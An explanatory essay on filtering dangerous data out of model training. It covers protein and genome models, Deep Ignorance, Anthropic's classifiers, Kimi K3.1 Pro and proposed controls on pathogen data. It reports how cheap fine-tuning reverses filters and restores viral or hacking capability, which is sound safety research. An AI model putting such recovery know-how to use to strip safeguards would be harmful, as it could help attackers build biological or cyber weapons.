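*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives some idea of how long such traces last in OLMo 2 1B. Researchers injected documents into the model's training and tracked their effect through the later stages that turned it into an assistant. About 89% of the measured effect of training on a document survived those stages. The trace left by a single copy was faint, and a test based on it ranked an injected document above a held-out one only about 70% of the time. The trace grew in proportion to the number of copies. The model also got better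 at predicting documents on the same subjects that were not in its training data, so a filter that catches one paper may achieve little if similar papers remain. The open stack let the researchers control exactly what the model was trained on and when, but they measured recognition of text, not useful knowledge.

Deleting more documents may hurt performance more as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough on a limited supply of text can benefit even from documents that standard quality filters would discard. The study didn't examine safety filters, but if the same holds for harmless documents that they delete by mistake, a broad filter like the one in Deep Ignorance could hurt a large model's performance more than it hurt a 6.9-billion-parameter model's.

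Some abilities may be impossible to separate at any size. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. GRAM's cybersecurity module is a start, but it was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted similar text, not whether it could break into a computer.

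## Do the results hold for models trained on proteins and genomes?

The results mostly hold, including the discouraging finding that further training can undo the filter. On 26 October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published the first study to train matched pairs of protein models at several sizes and then try to reverse the filter. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and barely affected anything else, and the effect grew with model size. But further training restored the largest model's lost performance for less than $80.

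### What these models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Public databases hold tens of millions of these strings. A protein language model trains on them much as an ordinary language model trains on text, with each amino acid as a token.

ESM-2 is a widely used family of protein models from Meta. As *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* explains, the model is trained to predict randomly hidden amino acids, with the same measure of error, −log *p*, as in ordinary pretraining. Evolution tends to preserve the parts of a protein that matter, so a model that predicts hidden amino acids well has also learned something about which changes a protein can tolerate, without being told what any protein does.

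Genome models do the same with DNA, whose alphabet has four letters. Researchers use both kinds of model to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules. The worry is that the same capabilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

### Filtering as a reason to release weights

A model that completes sequences doesn't hold a conversation in which it could refuse a request, so refusal training is of little use. Developers have mostly filtered the training data instead, and have cited that filtering when releasing weights.

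Evo 2 is a family of genome models from the Arc Institute, Stanford, Nvidia and others. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They did this to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to design human viruses. They released the weights, the training code and the whole dataset.

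ESM3-open is a 1.4-billion-parameter protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. EvolutionaryScale calls the result "a small but powerful and safe model".

Both developers checked that their models did badly on viruses. Evo 2's predictions did not correlate with how mutations affect human viral proteins, and when Brixi and colleagues tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was close to random. They warned that further training might get around the filter, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) later found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that it could, at least in part. Scale AI, which evaluated Evo 2 with Princeton and other partners, reported that the model may retain some knowledge of dangerous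 pathogens despite the filter, though the signal was weak and unreliable.

None of this shows how effective the Evo 2 filter was, because nobody has trained an unfiltered version. EvolutionaryScale did train an unfiltered counterpart to ESM3-open with the same amount of computation, and the filter clearly hurt predictions for viral proteins but not for others. However, Maiwald and colleagues note that this comparison did not establish how well the effect would survive further training, or whether that depends on model size.

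Evo 2 is a useful example of the limits of openness. Its release contains nearly everything an outsider needs, but the published dataset is the filtered one, and a new training run would be expensive. A common estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The smaller Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so a twin would take about 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly 18 times as much as the largest run in the ESM-2 study.

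### How the ESM-2 study worked

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a published recipe and a public database, UniRef50, which contains one representative protein from each cluster of similar proteins. The 2021 version they used has about 50 million representatives, including viral ones. A public taxonomy records which organism each came from, so the researchers could use these labels to select viral proteins. They did not need keyword lists or a classifier like the ones in Deep Ignorance, and they were much less likely to delete the wrong data.

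The researchers took their training recipe from Meta's ESM-2, whose architecture and settings are public. This saved design work and let them check their own training against Meta's. Their unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as Meta's, after 150,000 training steps instead of 500,000. However, ESM-2 isn't fully open, because Meta never published exactly which proteins it held back for testing. Some of the test proteins may therefore have been in the original model's training data. The researchers removed that uncertainty from their main comparison by retraining the unfiltered model themselves.

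The researchers built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did.

| Filter | Entries removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Human-infecting virus families | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Eukaryote-infecting virus families | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest filter covers homologues, which are proteins with similar sequences, usually because they share an ancestor. A model might otherwise learn about a viral protein from a closely related bacterial protein.

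They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters. In all, they trained 23 models on the Isambard cluster, each with a single seed.

### What filtering did to the models

The study had three tests. One measured how well a model filled in blanks in proteins it had not seen. Another used published laboratory experiments on thousands of mutations. For a mutation that replaces amino acid *a* with *b*, the model's score is

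log *p*(*b*) − log *p*(*a*),

and the test compares the model's ranking of mutations with the ranking from the experiments. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. The last test was about predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

The table shows how filtering changed results on viral proteins. A rise in prediction error is bad, and so is a fall in correlation.

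| Parameters | Rise in error, all viruses removed | Further rise with similar proteins removed | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | under 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | under 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gives the right amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered one. The changes in mutation correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models, so an experiment that stopped at 150 million parameters would have missed them.

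Filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but unfiltered models improved more. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the model trained without viruses. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

Other measures of non-viral performance were also nearly unchanged. Prediction error moved by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Predictions of which parts of a protein touch improved slightly for non-viral proteins in the two largest models, but worsened by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins at 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter did not noticeably raise non-viral prediction error either, although about 1.9 million of the entries it deleted were not viral. This is a better result than most text filters achieve, probably in part because the labels were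 clean.

Longer training might have made the effect bigger. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when the runs ended.

### One family of viruses

The effect was uneven across viral families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in error among viral families with enough test proteins to measure. In the mutation results, the average correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, and this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. The average fall on the other 25 viral experiments works out at about 0.07.

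This is probably because the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The mutation score barely changed for influenza's family.

The effects were concentrated among proteins from human-infecting viruses, as the study's abstract says, but most of the effect came from viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. At 650 million parameters, prediction error rose by 0.361 for these unlisted viruses and by only 0.070 for listed pathogens other than influenza A. The filter therefore had the least effect on the pathogens where it would matter most, apparently because ESM-2 was never very good at modeling them. Other protein models do better on viruses, and filtering might reduce their performance more.

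### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the kind of data the filter had removed, and counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. Models of all sizes recovered on average, though a few individual experiments still fell short.

For the 3-billion-parameter model with the broadest filter, matching the twin's prediction error took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $47 to $79 at $4 per H100-hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested that model at only four points during its recovery. Recovery on the mutation test was cheaper, at roughly $16 to $23. The $47 to $79 estimate is also for a group of viral proteins on which the model was slow to recover, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria, so it is closer to an upper limit than an average.

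By the formula above, the original training run took

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about $19,000 at the same price. Reversing the filter therefore took between 0.25% and 0.42% of the computation used to train the model. It did slightly worsen the models' performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues say the cost of reversing a filter could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, which seems optimistic. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost rose roughly in line with model size. If that continued, reversing a filter on a model the size of the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, would still cost less than $3,000. Two model sizes are a poor basis for a forecast, but the cost would have to start rising much faster to stop anyone with a research budget.

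### Why the language-model results look better

The results of Deep Ignorance and a paper published a year later are closer than descriptions of them suggest. When the University of Oxford announced Deep Ignorance in 2025, it quoted Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute calling data filtration "a powerful tool in helping developers balance safety and innovation". The later paper, co-written by researchers at the same institute, found filtering "not durable" against cheap further training.

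Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a much weaker safeguard, while Maiwald and colleagues measured what full recovery required. The two filters are about equally weak in dollar terms, since the attack on Deep Ignorance would cost around $50. That attack amounted to only about 0.06% of the original training, several times less than the protein models needed. But it ended before the language model had fully recovered, so the two figures don't show which filter is more durable.

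The availability of data is a more important difference. O'Brien and colleagues relied on biothreat text being hard to collect. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so Maiwald and colleagues' estimate excludes the cost of finding it. A filter that depends on data being scarce is much less useful in a field with large open databases.

Proteins may also have more in common with each other than texts on different subjects do. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so a filtered model can still learn much of what it needs from those. The results fit this explanation. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than predictions of whether a mutation makes a protein unstable, which depends heavily on general chemistry. Further training on non-viral experiments also improved the filtered model's viral predictions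 somewhat, though the unfiltered model stayed clearly ahead after the same training. In Deep Ignorance, further training on Wikipedia did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Wikipedia articles resemble a biothreat exam much less than protein experiments resemble each other.

In the studies, filtering took more away from larger models, but the results on recovery differ. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models did not need a growing share of their training tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models did. These shares aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, while every protein model got the same amount. The protein trend is also uncertain at the largest sizes. The formula implies that the 650-million-parameter model needed about 0.3%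 of its original training to recover, which falls within the range for the 3-billion-parameter model.

These results cover one architecture and one method of attack, and attacks that need fewer resources may exist. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would work less well for protein models that look up related sequences while they run. Such models could use what they look up, much as the filtered language models could use an abstract in their prompt. Nobody has established how changes in any of these scores relate to the risk of an outbreak. A low score on viral proteins is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a recovered score doesn't show that the model could be used as a weapon.

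The finding is still awkward for developers who release weights because they filtered the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to the models, or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks. They did not release their models, the data they removed or their fine-tuning code, so other researchers can't reuse their matched pairs as they have reused Deep Ignorance's.

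They base their case for controlling data on the narrower filters, which removed only some viral families. The models mostly got worse at those families and not at the others, so a model seems to need data from a family to become good at it. That is encouraging for proposals to restrict new data on the most dangerous viruses, but it helps less with the viruses already in UniRef50, which anyone can download.

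## Can filtering be tested without an open stack?

Developers can test filtering without an open stack because they have private ones. Anthropic trained matched pairs of models in 2025 without publishing the corpus, the code or the models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a comparison with and without filtering on a model about 400 times the size of those in Deep Ignorance. Outsiders have to trust the results both companies reported. People who have only a model's weights can answer other questions, mainly what the model can do now and how much further training it would take to make it more dangerous.

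### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test a filter on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It wrote the harmless documents as answers to ordinary science questions from MMLU and the harmful ones as answers to questions from WMDP.

They used these documents to compare six ways of detecting harmful text. The one that needed the least compute searched for names on a list. Another had Sonnet apply a written policy. A third used a "canary" model trained on harmful text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

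Sonnet with the written policy had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller classifier, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94. They then trained language models on data from three filters: the small classifier alone, the classifier plus the list of names, and the classifier plus Sonnet.

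The list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet made the filter ineffective, even though Sonnet had come top in the earlier comparison. The resulting models did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. They had to train the models to discover that the filter failed, because the classifier scores could not have shown it. This is a good argument for running the full experiment on every new filter.

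With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. By the above-chance measure, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%, and differences between seeds could widen that range. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge and science did not fall significantly, and the maths results were noisy. The researchers tried several thresholds and highlighted one, so the headline figure may slightly overstate the benefit.

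The unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that a test-taker would get on the biology part of WMDP by always picking the longest answer, so the model probably knew little that a filter could remove. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium". They left fine-tuning attacks, and attacks that put the information in the prompt, to future work.

### Why Anthropic chose something else

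In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less when a model contains little information about weapons.

But removing only the text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, according to Wei. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists. Models were also starting to look things up for themselves. Anthropic tried filtering for that too, but did not get enough assurance from it.

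The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. It can update them quickly when someone finds a new way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing research on how to control AI systems from training data.

O'Brien replied that accounts like this are useful but that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He wanted to know:

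- How much harmless knowledge of nearby subjects did the models lose along with the dangerous knowledge?
- Was the filter a simple blocklist, or did it have several stages?
- Did Anthropic replace the deleted documents with related harmless ones, or fine-tune the models on safe biology afterwards?
- Were the tests textbook questions, or realistic tasks that experts had written for agents?
- Did Anthropic run all these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

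The choice of replacement data could change the result. O'Brien wrote that in his own project, adding more general biology data had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also suggested that a company could avoid the trade-off by giving nearly everyone a model trained on filtered data, then training a second version on the deleted text for biologists who register.

Wei's statement is consistent with the experiment, because a filter can remove a third of a small model's above-chance score and still do far too little to make a frontier model safe. Anthropic also keeps its weights private, so it can screen every conversation instead of relying on filtering. But Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether broad filtering failed or Anthropic stopped before finding a version that worked.

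The argument about looking things up is easier to assess because O'Brien and colleagues had already found that filtered models can use information supplied in a prompt.

Outsiders could also build a similar classifier, run it on a public corpus and train their own pairs of models. That would test Anthropic's idea, but it wouldn't verify the figure Anthropic reported, because outsiders don't know the size of the model, the contents of the corpus or how much the filter deleted. Questioning Claude would help even less. Anthropic trained the paired models for an experiment, and if today's Claude won't answer a question about a pathogen, the user can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse or was blocked by a classifier.

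### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's case is different because anyone can download its filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company released the model in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were available. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot's filter targeted hacking rather than biology. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

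The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that, on the same test, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%.

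A model can't produce a working exploit by guessing, so the chance level is close to zero and the filter removed about 10% of the score, or about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts may hide some of the effect. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, these scores would imply that success on a single attempt fell from about 54% to 43%. That is a bigger drop, but the released model is still very good at hacking.

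Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the absolute frontier of hacking ability with its open weights. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it.

This comparison provides little evidence about filtering pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training stages after pretraining. Both versions presumably had whatever knowledge of hacking K3 gained during pretraining. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted at K3's launch that Moonshot did not disclose the model's training data, so outsiders cannot examine it.

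### What the weights reveal about Kimi

Outsiders can measure how capable a released model is. The UK AI Security Institute did so on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. No open-weight model before Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached this level.

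AISI's result roughly supports Moonshot's claim to be behind the best closed models, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. It also means that a model whose developer advertised reduced hacking skills set a new high for open-weight models. That matters more than the 9.5 points to a government deciding how worried to be. The result can't confirm the 9.5 points, because AISI compared the model with Claude, not with an unfiltered Kimi.

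A poor result would have been hard to interpret too. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, might explain K3's weakness at exploits. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. A model trained that way could pick up general coding skill while seeing few exploits. If Moonshot had announced a filter for K3, people might easily have credited the low score to the filter.

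To measure the effect of filtering, an outsider would also need the model trained on unfiltered data. Moonshot has one, but publishing it would release the biothreat knowledge that the filtering was meant to remove. Any developer that filters a frontier model's training data would have the same reason to keep the unfiltered version secret. EleutherAI didn't face this problem because its unfiltered model was no more dangerous than models people could already download.

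### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI provided less information about gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text from the pretraining data, especially text about hazardous biology. It does not say how much text it removed or give scores for an unfiltered version.

Casper and colleagues call this filtering ineffective, but outsiders can judge only that the finished model still had too much biothreat knowledge. They can't tell how much it would have had without the filtering.

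In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This result is directly relevant to whether releasing the weights was safe, but it doesn't show what the filter contributed. Anyone with the weights, the skills and enough chips could try a similar test.

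### Experiments that start from finished weights

Researchers without a corpus can still run many experiments on somebody else's weights. For example, they can continue pretraining a finished model on text they choose. Training two copies on different text gives a controlled comparison of that last stage, which can show what the new text adds or how much of it is needed to restore an ability that a safeguard removed. But continued pretraining, like restarting from a late checkpoint, can't recreate a model that was never trained on a subject.

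It also gets expensive with large models. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s before any training began. Without the unfiltered version's weights, outsiders also couldn't use that version as the target for full recovery.

Distillation into a new model gets closer to a filtering experiment. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's next-token probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The trained model gave similar answers to the one it imitated, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. When the student started from random weights instead, the ability was much harder to restore. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers but differ greatly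 in what an attacker could get out of them.

The researchers turned this into a method called UNDO. They apply ordinary unlearning to a model, damage its weights with random noise, and then train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damage step is

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *αβN*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *N* is a set of random weights and *β* sets their scale. Raising *α* from 0 towards 1 destroys more of the original model, so the repair costs more but leaves less of the hidden ability behind. At the strongest setting, the result resisted fine-tuning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% of the computation, and the researchers needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

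This is probably the best substitute for retraining, and an outsider could use it to find out whether a model that lacks some ability is still useful. They can't use it to find out which documents to delete, because the unlearning step determines what the model loses. The strongest results also come from languages and arithmetic, not biology. Lee and colleagues had to train filtered models from scratch to measure how well the method worked.

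Unlearning on its own takes much less compute. It can show whether a developer can suppress an ability in a model that already has it, and for how long. The usual tests measure only what remains in the weights, which is too narrow for an agent that reads files and searches databases. *K-Bench* (2026) measures leaks of private information through those other routes. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, the leak score for material in the agent's context reached 0.992 out of 1, and two standard unlearning tests could not detect this. The benchmark used personal data rather than biology, but filtered models have the same weakness.

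### Matching the claim to the access

| Claim about a model | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | The ability to run it, preferably without outside safeguards |
| It lacks the knowledge and isn't just refusing | The weights, so that testers can try to remove the refusals |
| Restoring the ability would cost a certain amount | The weights, suitable training data and chips |
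| The filter reduced the ability by a certain amount | The filtered model and its unfiltered twin |
| The filter deleted the right documents | The original corpus, or at least the deleted part and a sample of the rest |
| A different filter would work better | An editable corpus, training code and enough chips to train new models |

Companies are most likely to advertise how much a filter reduced an ability, and checking that claim doesn't strictly require open data. Moonshot could let an institute such as AISI test both versions of Kimi privately and confirm the two scores on tasks that Moonshot had not chosen. Without the training records, though, the testers would have to trust Moonshot that the versions differed only in their data. They also couldn't learn from a private test whether a narrower or broader filter would have done better, because somebody would have to train a model with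 that filter first.

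## What limits how open the training data can be?

Anyone testing a new filter needs a corpus, but developers can't publish all the text they train on because some of it becomes more dangerous once someone selects and compiles it. Most of the rest belongs to people who never agreed to let others redistribute it.

### The documents a filter deletes

O'Brien and colleagues released the Deep Ignorance models, filtering code and unfiltered training mixes, but withheld the documents that their filter had deleted. They describe this as a precaution. They had worked only with proxy knowledge, and more capable open-weight models were already available. Using proxies, they say, let them be "relatively transparent" about their data and results. A team that filtered out genuinely dangerous text would probably have to publish less.

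Outsiders have good reasons to want the deleted documents. They could check how much harmless text the filter removed and whether the losses fell mainly on one subject, such as public health. They could also run a severe stress test by fine-tuning the filtered model on everything it missed. But an attacker would use the documents the same way. Publishing the filtered corpus instead doesn't solve the problem if the full corpus is also public, because anyone can compare the two and recover the deleted documents.

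Withholding the flagged documents achieves less than it might seem to, because they are all still in the unfiltered mix that EleutherAI published, and anyone with a filter can search for such documents by keeping what it flags. Repeating the original filtering run with a comparable filter would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per H100-hour, although building a good filter takes labelled examples and some skill.

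The researchers therefore withheld how the documents were sorted but left the text available. If Llama's estimate for flagged web pages applied to all the documents removed using the keyword list, only about 4 million of them contained proxy knowledge, and an attacker would still have to find those. The classifier's scores are more sensitive than the deleted text as a whole because they rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant.

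An auditor could learn a lot from a much smaller release. If experts labelled 1,000 randomly chosen deleted documents, they could estimate the share that were harmless to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The paper prints a few random examples, which reveal some odd mistakes but are too few to estimate a rate. A larger sample, with counts by subject and source, seems like a reasonable compromise. It wouldn't be enough for the full stress test or for finding rare mistakes, which would require supervised access to the whole set.

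WMDP uses supervised access for its biothreat papers, which people must apply to download. The papers are already published, so the restriction protects the experts' selection, which would take a lot of work to repeat. That seems more worthwhile than withholding the results of an easy search. But nobody can rebuild the Deep Ignorance keyword list from its original source without approval, and the restriction can't stop an approved user from passing the files on.

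### Proposals to restrict biological data

Some biosecurity researchers want to control sensitive data before it reaches a public corpus. They are mainly concerned with the viral sequences and laboratory measurements used to train protein and genome models, not with prose. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls around the 2025 conference that marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026) proposed that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open.

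*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, and describes its examples at each level as preliminary. Its co-authors include Aaron Maiwald and James Black, who have both tested filters on biological models.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
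| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on how easily human viruses spread, how severe they are, and how they evade immunity or treatment | Approval for the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

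For the highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where scientists run their code on the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Anyone who trained a model there on high-hazard data could not take the raw weights out. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists could appeal decisions.

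The rules would cover only newly created data. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Yassif argues that removing infectious disease data already on the internet is "likely to be futile" and could harm public health systems that depend on it. Most of the data that future biological models will need doesn't exist yet, so there is still time to decide who can have access to it.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, another of the paper's authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some guess what to exclude. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House science office draw up a framework for biological data controls. Moritz Hanke, also at Johns Hopkins, argued in Euronews (2026) that limits on data are promising because developers worldwide now release open-weight biological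 models.

Several American institutions made similar proposals in 2026. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposed a managed-access framework meant to help innovation as well as security. RAND recommended tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, was more concerned about open academic data than about drug companies' data, which is usually private already. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* called for a federal office to oversee biological data and for AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on. Such disclosure could help outsiders assess filters if it were detailed enough.

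These ideas have not become general US law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in mid-November, explains that the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

Some legislators want to make biological data easier to use. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from a congressional commission on biotechnology, describes a bill that would give researchers a single entry point to high-quality data. The project would cost $340 million over its first three years. The bill needn't conflict with tiered access, since it includes independent checks on security and its entry point would be a convenient place to verify users.

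A more basic objection is that nobody knows exactly which data to restrict. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that experts can't identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions while still allowing related useful ones, and that the main option is to exclude large swaths of data. The protein experiments are consistent with this, since removing all viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks in general, including ones that could help with vaccines.

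Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty. Their levels assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially important for training dangerous models. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if sequences turn out to be enough, the levels would need revision.

Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is a broadly sympathetic essay from the University of Virginia on how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak. This should help once officials recognise the outbreak, but researchers may need the data before then.

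### What data controls would mean for filtering experiments

Experiments on ordinary text would hardly change, because the proposed levels cover specialised biological data and the rules would not apply to existing corpora. Researchers could also keep training protein models on current public databases.

A matched pair needs an unfiltered model, and if that model were trained on new data at the higher hazard levels, its weights would have to stay inside the secure environment. Researchers could publish both models' scores, but outsiders couldn't download the pair and try new attacks, as they have with Deep Ignorance.

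This is awkward because Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to test the levels with filtering experiments, including or excluding particular datasets and measuring the effect. The secure environments would need enough chips to train large models, and the existing ones for health records weren't built for that. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can take part. Without one, only a few well-funded groups could probably run these experiments.

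The controls could also make filters more useful. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if attackers can't get the data needed to fine-tune a filtered model, developers have less reason to worry about releasing it openly. They also expect standard categories to improve the quality of training data. Consistent labels would make filters more accurate, as the public taxonomy of viruses did in the ESM-2 study.

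### What happened to the Pile

So far, copyright has done more than biosecurity to limit which corpora people can download. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which combined 22 datasets. One of them, Books3, held about 197,000 books from Bibliotik, a pirate site. According to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*, the Pile became a standard resource for training language models, but the pirated books became a liability for developers.

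In July 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance sent a takedown request to The Eye, the site that hosted Books3. Rights Alliance told Gizmodo that Books3 contained around 150 titles from its member companies, which is less than 0.1% of the collection. The Eye took down the whole collection. Hugging Face, which had a page linking to the download, later labelled the dataset "defunct" because of reported copyright infringement (*Add defunct message to dataset card*).

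The rest of the Pile later disappeared from The Eye too. The encyclopedia article *The Pile (dataset)* reports that three authors filed a class action in 2024, when copies of the original were still circulating. By September 2025, EleutherAI's *pile* page on Hugging Face had a description and a loading script but no data files. Oumi, which makes software for training models, says the script doesn't work with current versions of the standard data library.

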